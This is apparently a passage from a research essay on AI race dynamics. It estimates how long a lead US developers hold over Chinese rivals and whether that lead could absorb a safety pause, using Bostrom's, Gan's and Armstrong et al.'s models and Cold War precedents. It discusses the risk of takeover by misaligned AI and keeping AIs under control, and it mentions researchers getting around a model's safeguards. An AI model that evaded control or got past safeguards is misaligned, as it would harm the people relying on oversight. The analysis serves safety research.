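All of these figures compare models that outsiders can test, but Bostrom's argument concerns the lead between each project's best systems, including any it keeps to itself. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some staff were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only.

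If the leaders hold back models and the followers publish at once, public scores make the lead look too short. Suppose OpenAI has an unreleased model four months ahead of its public one, and Moonshot AI publishes each model as soon as it is ready. A measured lag of 4.4 months would then be a real lag of 8.4 months. The forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* began with an estimate of under two months, because Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and seemed to match Claude Opus 4.6 from February. But Anthropic already had its stronger Mythos model in February, and one comment put the true gap at about six months for that reason alone. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, and nobody outside those companies knows how much better they are than the public ones.

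Unreleased models also make it harder to tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic leads, because either company could be months ahead internally even if their public releases are a week apart.

Some restricted models are no stronger than their public versions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, and Anthropic gives only approved organisations access to Mythos. The safeguards can still affect scores. When Artificial Analysis tested the earlier Claude Fable 5, the system handed roughly 8 percent of tasks to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Outsiders could not test Mythos 5, the version without those safeguards, because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

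Release dates also depend on more than when a model is ready. Fortune reported that the US government temporarily imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. The government also initially told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners. A follower can close a measured gap during such a delay without developing models any faster.

Benchmarks stop showing differences between the best models as scores near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest part of FrontierMath, 99.9 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on ExploitBench, the Chrome test on which Kimi K3 had scored 32 percent. Because no model can score above 100 percent, the measured gap on ExploitBench can no longer grow, even if the leader's actual lead is growing.

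Small differences in score can also correspond to large differences in time. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found the best American and Chinese models only 2.7 percent apart, according to Caixin Global (2026). Kimi K3's ECI score was about 3 percent below Claude Fable 5's, which amounted to a lag of more than four months. A high score does not guarantee useful work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

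### Distillation

Followers can shorten a lag by distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer still needs data centres and engineers, but it can skip much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. Any customer can try distillation, but unlike theft of the model's files, it gives a follower only the outputs that customers can see.

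On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks that July, Reuters (2026) reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

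An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The test results fit the idea that distillation helped, but they don't show how much. The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason why Kimi K3 trailed so far behind on the cyber tests. This makes sense because safeguards on public American models block much hacking work, so a distiller would have little of it to copy. But the same pattern could appear if Moonshot AI had put more effort into coding for websites than into hacking.

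It is unclear how much the gap has narrowed. AISI's figures fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, while Epoch's estimate of the gap between open and closed models rose from three months to four. Computing power probably also affects the gap. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. If Chinese developers have stayed within eight months of the leaders with so much less hardware, they must be compensating in other ways, whether through distillation, published research or their own ideas.

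If the leaders stopped releasing models, a follower that relied heavily on distillation would slow down because it would have nothing new to copy, and its catch-up time could be much longer than its present lag. A follower with good methods of its own would continue at nearly the same speed. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), written at OpenAI, includes the way AI capabilities spread among the factors that determine how fast an advantage erodes, and lists the pace of that spread as an open question.

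### The measured leads beside Bostrom's range

Bostrom expected gaps of a few months to a few years. By most of the better measurements, the American frontier is four to eight months ahead of the best Chinese models, which is at the bottom of that range. Most of those four to eight months also fall between the short and long gaps in his examples. The public gap between OpenAI and Anthropic has recently been only weeks, which is shorter than his range and closest to the one-month gap in human spaceflight. Only Europe's lag, at six to 16 months, is in the middle of his range.

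These lags are shorter than the fission bomb's 49 months, but that figure is the time between the first and second projects reaching the same milestone. A six-month AI lag is the current gap between projects that are still advancing, and none has yet reached the milestone Bostrom cared about. The current figures are a better guide to the gap at that milestone than rockets and bombs are, unless one company's internal models begin to do most of its research before then.

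## How long a safety delay a lead can absorb

The best American AI developers are probably four to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but may be only weeks apart from each other. A leader that does its safety work still finishes first only if its lead is longer than its safety delay, the extra time the work takes. Test scores roughly indicate the lead, but nobody has measured the delay, so an analyst can only assume a length for it and check whether it is shorter than the lead.

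### Bostrom's six gaps

The six gaps on Bostrom's list are 1, 4, 4, 36, 49 and 60 months. The table shows how many of them are longer than a given delay.

| Safety delay | Leads long enough to cover it |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 month | 6 of 6 |
| Between 1 and 4 months | 5 of 6 |
| Between 4 and 36 months | 3 of 6 |
| Between 36 and 49 months | 2 of 6 |
| Between 49 and 60 months | 1 of 6 |
| More than 60 months | None |

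Three of the six leads, those for the fission bomb, the fusion bomb and the MIRV, were long enough to absorb a safety delay of six months or of almost three years. No lead on the list falls between four months and 36 months, so a better estimate of the delay would change this count only if it fell outside that range.

This hole in the list comes partly from Bostrom's choice of milestones. A nine-month delay fits inside two of the six leads if we use the shortest reasonable gap for each technology, and inside five if we use the longest. So whether a leader would usually have had time for nine months of safety work depends on the milestones.

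### A pause during a one-year takeoff

Bostrom's example of a one-year takeoff gives clearer limits, because it sets a schedule for both projects. The follower starts six months behind, reaches crossover in month 15 and finishes in month 18. The leader finishes in month 12, plus the length of any pause.

| Leader's pause | Leader finishes | Follower's position at that point |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 12 | 3 months short of crossover |
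| 2 months | Month 14 | 1 month short of crossover |
| 3 months | Month 15 | At crossover |
| 5 months | Month 17 | 1 month from finishing |
| 6 months | Month 18 | Finishing at the same time |

The leader stays first if it pauses for less than six months, but it finishes before the follower reaches crossover only if it pauses for less than three. The limit that matters depends on what the leader must do afterwards. If its safe system must stop the follower from completing an unsafe one, a five-month pause leaves it one month to do so. A follower past crossover is also harder to hold back, because it no longer depends much on staff or ideas from outside.

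A two-month pause moves the leader's finish to month 14 whether it comes near the beginning or near the end.

So far the delay has been a fixed number of months, which fits some safety work, such as a set of tests on a finished system. Other safety work, such as having people check each piece of code that an AI writes, causes a delay proportional to the length of the project. If the checks add 25 percent to the schedule, a one-year project takes three months longer and a five-year project takes 15 months longer.

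If the delay is proportional, the lead required also depends on how far away powerful AI is. If the remaining effort would take T months and safety work adds a fraction f, the leader needs a lead L > f × T. A six-month lead covers a 25 percent slowdown only if less than two years of work remain. In Bostrom's one-year takeoff, the careful leader would finish in month 15, just as the follower reached crossover. In a 20-year takeoff, it would finish five years late, long after a rival six months behind had passed it. Preparing safety methods in advance might reduce f, but nobody knows by how much.

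### Why catch-up time can be longer than the lead

The subtraction also assumes that the follower keeps its normal speed while the leader waits, but a follower that relies on distilling the leader's models would slow down. *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the American lead at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

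A Chinese developer six months behind will match today's American models in six months. In the meantime, it can learn from newer American models, up to six months ahead of the ones it is matching. If the Americans stop, the best models it can learn from are the ones it is trying to match, and it has to find the missing ideas itself.

If r is the follower's speed without this help, as a fraction of normal speed, then

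catch-up time = L / r.

A lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of a year imply that r, the follower's speed as a fraction of the leader's, is between a third and two thirds. Suppose the lead is six months and r is one half. During a nine-month pause, the follower makes four and a half months of progress, so the leader is still a month and a half ahead when it resumes. Subtracting the whole pause from the lead would instead put the leader three months behind.

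The one-year figure is a judgment and could be too high or too low. An American halt might persuade the Chinese government that the technology deserved a crash programme, as Hiroshima persuaded Stalin. But Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China as very far behind in chip production, which would limit how much it could speed up.

Theft can also make catch-up time shorter than the lead. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep a determined government out of their systems. If so, racing to superhuman AI might give China the same system almost immediately. Slowing down while urgently improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarizes a plan for a safety-minded leading company, describes an early slowdown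 as having basically no downside if Chinese progress comes mostly from leaked American work and American companies can coordinate.

The year of catch-up time is for the United States as a whole, and would apply if a rule held back every American developer at once. A company that paused alone could be overtaken by the American company just behind it, which has its own methods and probably wouldn't slow down much. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, wrote that it was unclear which developer was ahead and estimated any lead at a few months. The United States could therefore delay for about a year without losing its lead, but one of its companies could delay for only weeks.

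Even the AI Futures Project thinks slowing down in one country would provide at most a year or so of extra time unless China also slowed. An international agreement could provide years, potentially decades.

### What a year of delay could buy

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, built a model to find out whether a year is enough. In the model, a regulator wants to promise that the risk of catastrophe will never exceed a monthly ceiling, and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, since a rival could then take the lead.

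The model starts with an AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with one that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months. The developer's computing power doubles every six months. At first, 50 percent of it goes to making AI more capable, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Catastrophe means losing control of AI irreversibly, and its hazard, or rate per month, is

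hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S).

F is the capability of the best model. The function h gives the hazard of operating a model that capable, and k gives the hazard of each step to a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards. Each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the hazard. If the total hazard over the period is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 percent probability means a total hazard of about 1.39.

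Under this formula, a pause still carries risk because it removes the danger of taking development steps but not the danger of operating the current model. Gan tested a rule that lengthened development by a year by holding back computing power for capability research. If safety research achieved nothing, the rule raised the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

If safety research does work, the minimum time it needs follows in four steps.

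1. Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. That is about 57 times the ceiling of 0.0492. A month at 2.82 would mean a 94 percent chance of catastrophe, and a month at the ceiling just under 5 percent.
2. To cut the hazard by a factor of 57, S must reach ln 57, or about 4.05. This is the same as halving the hazard 5.8 times.
3. With all computing power on safety research, S grows by at most 0.236 a month, so each halving takes 2.9 months.
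4. The developer therefore needs at least 4.05 / 0.236 = 17.2 months of learning.

The 17.2 months are a minimum total time, not a safety delay. The developer has 30 months in total, the 18 it would take at full speed plus the 12 that the deadline allows, and it can keep learning while it builds. But if safety research were only 0.57 times as productive as Gan's central value, the minimum would be 30 months, and at any lower productivity no plan could keep both promises. Even this limit is optimistic, because it leaves no computing power for building the AI.

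Gan's own plan puts everything into safety for 12 months and then follows the original schedule a year late. Computing power quadruples during the wait, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research can use the rest. The plan meets both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the central value. At exactly 0.69, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed even with the central productivity. Customers would get nothing for 30 months and would lose 13 percent of the value of the service over five years.

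The same plan gives an actual length for the safety delay. If all the spare computing power goes to safety, Gan's condition for staying under the ceiling gives these shortest delays:

| Productivity of safety research, relative to Gan's central value | Shortest delay |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | None |
| 1 | 4.5 months |
| 0.8 | 8.6 months |
| 0.69 | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 22.5 months |

At the central value, a lead of about five months would be enough, so most of the four-to-eight-month range covers it. At 0.8, the United States would probably need the extra time from a longer catch-up. At half the central value, the delay is five times as long, and neither the four-to-eight-month lead nor the longer catch-up would cover it. The plan's delay depends far more on how well safety research works than on anything a developer could learn about its rivals.

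The main inputs to the model are all judgments. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75 percent and the year of catch-up time as parts of a worked example. It also guessed that a good system of outside risk assessment could cut the probability of catastrophe to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead. Gan treated that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to achieve it. If the guess had been 60 percent, the same method would give less than half the productivity and a minimum learning time of more than 31 months, so no plan could meet the ceiling in time.

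Gan cites much lower estimates of the danger from other forecasters. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave 25 percent for an AI takeover by 2100, and the median AI researcher in surveys gave 5 to 10 percent. A lower starting risk leaves Gan's thresholds unchanged only because the ceiling falls with it. If full speed carried a 10 percent risk but the ceiling and the productivity stayed the same, the minimum learning time would be about six months.

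The model also assumes that what people learn from early systems still applies to much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge became useless, the 12-month plan would succeed only if research productivity exceeded its central value. This assumption is probably the most doubtful part of the model, given Yudkowsky's early warning that ordinary AI techniques might be useless for Friendly AI.

Some safety work might not use up any lead. Gan found in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) that a developer can take the computing power for it from customers instead of capability research, so that no stage is delayed. In the model, this cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, and customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff. Even a leader with no time to spare could therefore become much safer, at a financial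 cost.

### Estimates of the delay

Estimates of how long the safety work would take range from a few months to a delay with no fixed end. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt sorted strategies by the political support they would need and the time they would allow. Plan A depends on strong international cooperation and allows ten years. Plan B depends on the American government and allows one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months and tries to hand the remaining work to AI quickly, even if the result is somewhat "janky". Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of an AI takeover range from 7 percent under Plan A to 75 percent when almost nobody makes an effort.

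People who hope a delay of months would be enough are counting on AI to do most of the work at many times the usual speed. But *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* predicts that people would become the bottleneck, because they would have to understand the research well enough to know it was right. Past a certain point, a smarter AI would only produce results faster than people could check them.

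That plan assumes a lead of one to 12 months and a company willing to make major sacrifices for safety, yet it still describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome. It also calls for the company to keep part of its lead in reserve, because the AIs that will take over the work need time to proceed safely too. With a reserve of R months, the requirement becomes L > D + R, so a six-month lead with a two-month reserve leaves less than four months for the pause.

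One option in the same plan that doesn't rely on trusting AI is to emulate human brains on computers and let those minds manage the transition. The plan's tentative estimate is that this would take three to five years, even with powerful AI and a huge budget. Of Bostrom's six leads, only the 49-month and 60-month ones clearly fall in that range.

According to the summary of his 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo also thinks three months would be too short to align AI, though he considers the problem probably solvable. Gan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that slowing down could allow a year or two for safety research and testing.

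If the guess that a year cuts the risk from 75 to 40 percent is right, and each further year reduced the remaining hazard in the same proportion, the risk would be about 17 percent after two years and 7 percent after three. The later years would probably achieve less, since researchers would solve the easier problems first. The risk may keep falling as people wait without AI ever becoming completely safe, in which case the length of D depends on how much risk they will accept. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China work to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A company's lead would cover only a small part of those ten years.

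Yudkowsky and Soares think no lead is long enough and want an indefinite ban on superintelligence. According to Bostrom, they seem to want people to build it eventually, but only after a very long delay, and they suggest first creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses.

Bostrom himself now argues for a short pause. His 2026 paper compares the risk of launching superintelligence with the cost of waiting, since about 170,000 people die every day and he expects a safe superintelligence to prevent most deaths from disease and ageing. In its simplest version, people have a yearly death rate m₀ of 1/40 before launch and m₁ of 1/1400 after a successful one. The risk that the launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r. Expected lifespan is longest if the launch comes after

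t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)] years.

Suppose safety research halves the risk every year, which makes r about 0.69. An initial risk of 5 percent then justifies waiting about seven months, 20 percent about two and a half years, and 50 percent almost four years. In each case people should launch once the risk has fallen to about 3.4 percent, because waiting longer would cause more deaths than it prevented. If research removed 90 percent of the risk each year, an initial risk of 20 percent would justify waiting only about 15 months.

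A "short" delay in Bostrom's sense can therefore be longer than any lead AI developers now have. In this calculation, only the delay for a 5 percent risk fits within a lead of four to eight months. Bostrom also considers only people alive today, so someone who mainly wanted to prevent human extinction would accept a longer wait. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers.

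His formula gives the delay that is worth its drawbacks, and Gan's table gives the delay needed to stay under a ceiling. The two can differ a lot, so a pause might be too short to make AI safe and still be the best one available.

### When in the takeoff a month is worth most

Most of these writers would save the pause for late in development. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after human-level AI becomes possible, because researchers can finally study the actual system and use it to help them. He divides the time after that into four stages:

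- very rapid progress for perhaps weeks to months;
- fast progress for about a year;
- slower progress for several years, at about the same pace as before the system existed;
- very slow progress from then on.

With these assumptions, the best pause usually lasts months or a few years. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice suits a developer with a modest lead better than his simpler formula, since a lead of a few months could cover most or all of the first stage. The second would take roughly the whole year that China might need to catch up.

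The AI Futures Project also wants most of the extra time to come late in the takeoff, when the danger is greatest and the AIs are smart enough to help with safety work, and this affects which rules it prefers. A government cap on the share of computing power that companies could use for capability research would add most of the extra months while the AIs were still fairly weak. Barring companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research would slow progress more at higher levels of capability.

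*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* recommends that the company stop when its AIs are capable enough, but not yet trustworthy enough, to take over AI research and safety work. It would then spend most of its lead making them trustworthy. Waiting that long to stop makes sense only if people can keep the AIs under control in the meantime.

Gan gets the opposite answer from the main version of the model, in which a month is worth most at the very beginning. The value of pausing for a month is roughly

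m × A − w,

where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is all the hazard still to come, and w is the hazard of standing still. At the start this is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024, or about 0.117, so a month removes roughly 8 percent of the total hazard. Later on, less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce, and the current model is more dangerous to keep running. After month 15.9 of the 18, a pause with the usual amount of safety research makes catastrophe more likely.

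In this model, knowledge gained in month 1 protects against the danger of the last three months just as well as knowledge gained in month 15, and it also protects during the months in between. Gaining it early is therefore better than waiting, even though three quarters of the danger comes in those last three months.

Gan then tested two assumptions that favour waiting: that safety research becomes three times as productive as the AIs improve, and that half of the early knowledge is lost by the end. With only the higher productivity, pausing at the start is still best. With only the loss of knowledge, the best time to pause is month 2.1, but the gain over pausing at the start is negligible. With both, the best time is month 9.2, when a 12-month pause cuts the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 at the start.

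Choosing the right month to pause adds about three points there, while pausing at all adds about 45. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because Gan's timeline starts when AI can already do all software engineering, which is roughly when the AI Futures Project is confident that strong limits should begin. Its members' median estimates for when AI will reach that point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether the limits should start sooner.

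A ceiling on monthly hazard restricts when a pause can begin. When Gan allowed three times as much hazard per month as in the main scenario, and kept both assumptions that favour waiting, only pauses that began between months 13.5 and 15.8 worked. After earlier pauses, too little of the knowledge remained to protect the final models, and later pauses began after the hazard had passed the ceiling. A developer would have had to recognise this window of little more than two months.

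Computing power also builds up during a pause, so development goes faster when it resumes. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire, but in Gan's model it can help, because the developer spends less time at each dangerous level. In that model, even if nobody learned anything, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 points, while one that began after month 12.8 would raise it. These results assume that taking a step faster makes it no more dangerous. If people need time to notice problems between one model and the next, the faster restart could be the worst part of the plan.

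Stopping early also has a drawback that the model doesn't include. Bostrom warns that people may decide an early pause was pointless and be less willing to pause when it would help. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, expects that an early, moderate slowdown would set a precedent and teach governments how to run a stricter one. It also worries that if everyone agrees to wait for a particular level of capability before slowing down, companies may pass that level before people agree they have reached it.

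## Whether a leader would know its lead and spend it on safety

A lead long enough to cover the delay from safety work helps only if the leader knows it has that lead and chooses to spend it on safety. Bostrom summarises a simple race model of this choice in Box 13 of *Superintelligence* (Chapter 14). *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the full version.

### A race in which safety costs performance

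Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's s is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster that hurts every team equally.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, the teams do not care who wins, and if e is 1, each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

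Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by g. Four steps give the most safety the leader can choose.

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − g.
2. If the follower does that, its AI succeeds with a probability of about s − g, so its expected payoff is s − g.
3. If the follower lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower's expected payoff is s × (1 − e).
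4. The follower therefore prefers to overtake when s − g > s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > g/e.

With a gap of g and enmity of e, the leader can choose safety of at most g/e, or complete safety if g is at least as large as e. If the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 1, its safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5 and the gap stays the same, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent, because the less hostile follower would rather accept the leader's success than take a big risk to prevent it.

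If the leader ignored the limit and chose a safety level of 0.8 when enmity was 1, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.5. The follower would prefer roughly even odds of success to losing, which it values at zero.

The gap g measures performance, but it can be roughly converted to months. If complete safety would delay a project by D months and progress is steady, a lead of L months is a gap of L/D. For example, a six-month lead with a 20-month delay gives g = 0.3. Complete safety then requires L ≥ e × D. When enmity (e) is at its maximum, this is close to the earlier condition, L > D. When enmity is 0.5, a lead half as long is enough. The conversion fails near crossover, when progress is far from steady.

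### More rivals and better information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk of disaster when capabilities are random. Their formulas give the following chances if each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
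| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every column of the table, mainly because the two most capable teams are likely to be closer together. When everyone's capability is known, the average gap between them is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. Outside the table's range, extra teams reduce the risk if capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took chances.

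Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can make the leader less careful. With two teams and an enmity of 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5 if neither knows anything about capabilities. If both know all capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead. That makes it more careful only when it leads by more than 0.5, which happens in a quarter of races. In the other three quarters, the leader sees that its rival is close and takes fewer precautions.

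Safety improves when a leader knows it has a long lead and worsens when a follower knows how far behind it is, because the follower then knows exactly how much safety to give up to win. A team that knows only its own capability behaves similarly. With two teams and enmity of 1, a team with capability 1 still chooses safety of 0.5, while one with capability 0.2 chooses 0.1.

This result depends on the follower believing it can still win. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a later paper on the same question, notes that a project may give up if it learns it is far behind, which lowers the risk, and that it may put too much into capability if it overestimates its rival.

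In 2013, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman thought real AI teams were close to the case where no team knows its own capability or its rivals', because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. That is much less true now that public tests rank the leading models within days of release. Teams still know less about their rivals' unreleased models, and in the paper's analysis that ignorance makes the race safer.

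### What later models change

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper, that a longer lead can make a race more dangerous, which it never does in the 2013 model. Their two players are states that learn about a technology over time and may use it early or wait. A more powerful version is more likely both to win and to cause a disaster. A state that waits until it has mastered the technology can use it without risk, but by then its rival may have won.

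If the follower is far behind, or not very hostile, it holds back, and the race is safer than if the two were level. If the follower is hostile and only moderately far behind, it may gamble on a version of the technology it does not understand. In that case, the risk falls if the follower catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this follower to a runner who is just far enough behind that only a shortcut could win. The leader also has a reason to hurry, because winning early would stop the follower from gambling.

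They also found that safer technology can make the race more dangerous. In one example with fairly low enmity, if the most powerful version they can build has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster each time someone uses it, the leader and the follower both hold back, and they use a weaker version once they are level. If that chance is below about 17 percent, they use the most powerful version at every stage. Research that cut the risk per use from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. A large enough improvement does reduce the overall risk.

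Companies face a different temptation. Gan (2026) studied it in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using the same takeoff model as the earlier papers on pauses. Several labs race through the takeoff, and the first to arrive is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any lab destroys the value of them all. A lab that goes faster therefore gets all the benefit of its better odds while bearing only part of the danger it creates.

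A lab will accept one more month of delay only if the month reduces the total hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning. With three labs, r = 0.25 percent, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075, the threshold is about 8.3 percent a month. If one rule set the pace for every lab, no lab could gain a head start, and the threshold would equal r, 0.25 percent a month.

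| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, and the 75 percent is an assumption carried over from the AI Futures Project. These figures are therefore not evidence that labs would race this hard. In the model, one careful lab could do little to slow the others. If one of the three slowed down slightly, the others would not respond, and if it slowed down a lot, they would only partly match it.

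For the same reason, Gan is doubtful about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In the model, forcing every lab to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent. The labs offset part of this reduction by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent.

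### Leaders who misjudged the race

All of this assumes that the competitors at least know roughly where they stand. In the twentieth century, governments often did not.

The Allied atomic bomb project began as a race against Germany. German scientists had discovered fission, and refugee physicists such as Leo Szilard feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a large effort. It expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and it needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, the German project's leading physicist, also could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. The United States fully committed to its own project that September, three months after Germany had dropped out of the race.

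By the end of 1944, American investigators in liberated France had found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos once he believed the race was over, but almost everyone else stayed. In 1942, Edward Teller had raised the possibility that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The calculations behind this fear turned out to be flawed, but physicists were still worried about a catastrophe up to the first test, according to Stafford and colleagues. They carried out the test in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

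The Manhattan Project is probably the clearest case of a leader learning that it had far more time than it thought, and it did not slow down. The war with Japan was still going on, so a delay would have had serious consequences that an AI company does not face. But the project also had money, staff and a goal by then, and the original reason for hurrying, the fear of a German bomb, no longer mattered much.

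American forecasts put the first Soviet bomb too far in the future. Some estimated that it would take a decade. In July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date, but the Soviet Union tested its bomb the following month. If the United States had planned a long safety pause around the CIA's date, it would have overestimated its lead by almost four years.

The "missile gap" was a mistaken American belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in ICBMs. In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred ICBMs, perhaps as early as 1959, and thousands in the 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In 1961 the United States actually had about forty ICBMs and the Soviet Union had four, so the United States had rushed to catch up when it was already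 ahead.

During the "bomber gap" a few years earlier, American estimates put the Soviet long-range fleet in the hundreds, and the United States built up its own to more than 2,500 aircraft. The Soviet Union had about 30 of its new M-4 bombers in 1956 and never built more than 93. The Soviet government made a similar mistake in the 1970s. It assumed that the United States was cheating on the treaty banning biological weapons and built the largest biological weapons programme in history, although the Americans had shut theirs down.

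Most of these errors made a rival look stronger than it was. This may be usual when military planners prepare for the worst and a weaker rival has reason to bluff. But the forecasts of the Soviet bomb made the rival look weaker than it was, and that error is more dangerous for a leader that wants to pause.

AI may be harder to judge than bombers. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. They argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, although a congressional commission recommended in 2024 that the United States start a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. If they are right, the United States might start the race it fears, much as it did with missiles.

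China's leading AI companies are only months behind, so the comparison with Germany in 1942 is not exact. But a company that sells good models a few months after its rivals is not necessarily part of a national effort to build superintelligence. A lag in capability does not show what the follower is trying to build, and in models of AI races, the follower's goal matters as much as the size of the gap.

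### What the United States did with its nuclear monopoly

During its 49-month monopoly on atomic bombs, the United States used two on Japan, both within a month of its first test. It never used one against the Soviet Union, though some people urged it to attack or threaten an attack while it was the only country with the bomb.

The closest the United States came to spending its nuclear lead on safety was the Baruch Plan, which it presented to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, from mines to reactors, and punish violators without any country having a veto. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and give up the ones it had. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, with inspection coming later. By the end of the year the plan had effectively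 failed.

Each side had good reason to distrust the order of steps the other proposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own bomb project while the United States still had a monopoly. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its lead before it could check whether anyone else was building a bomb. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme and probably would not have accepted any version.

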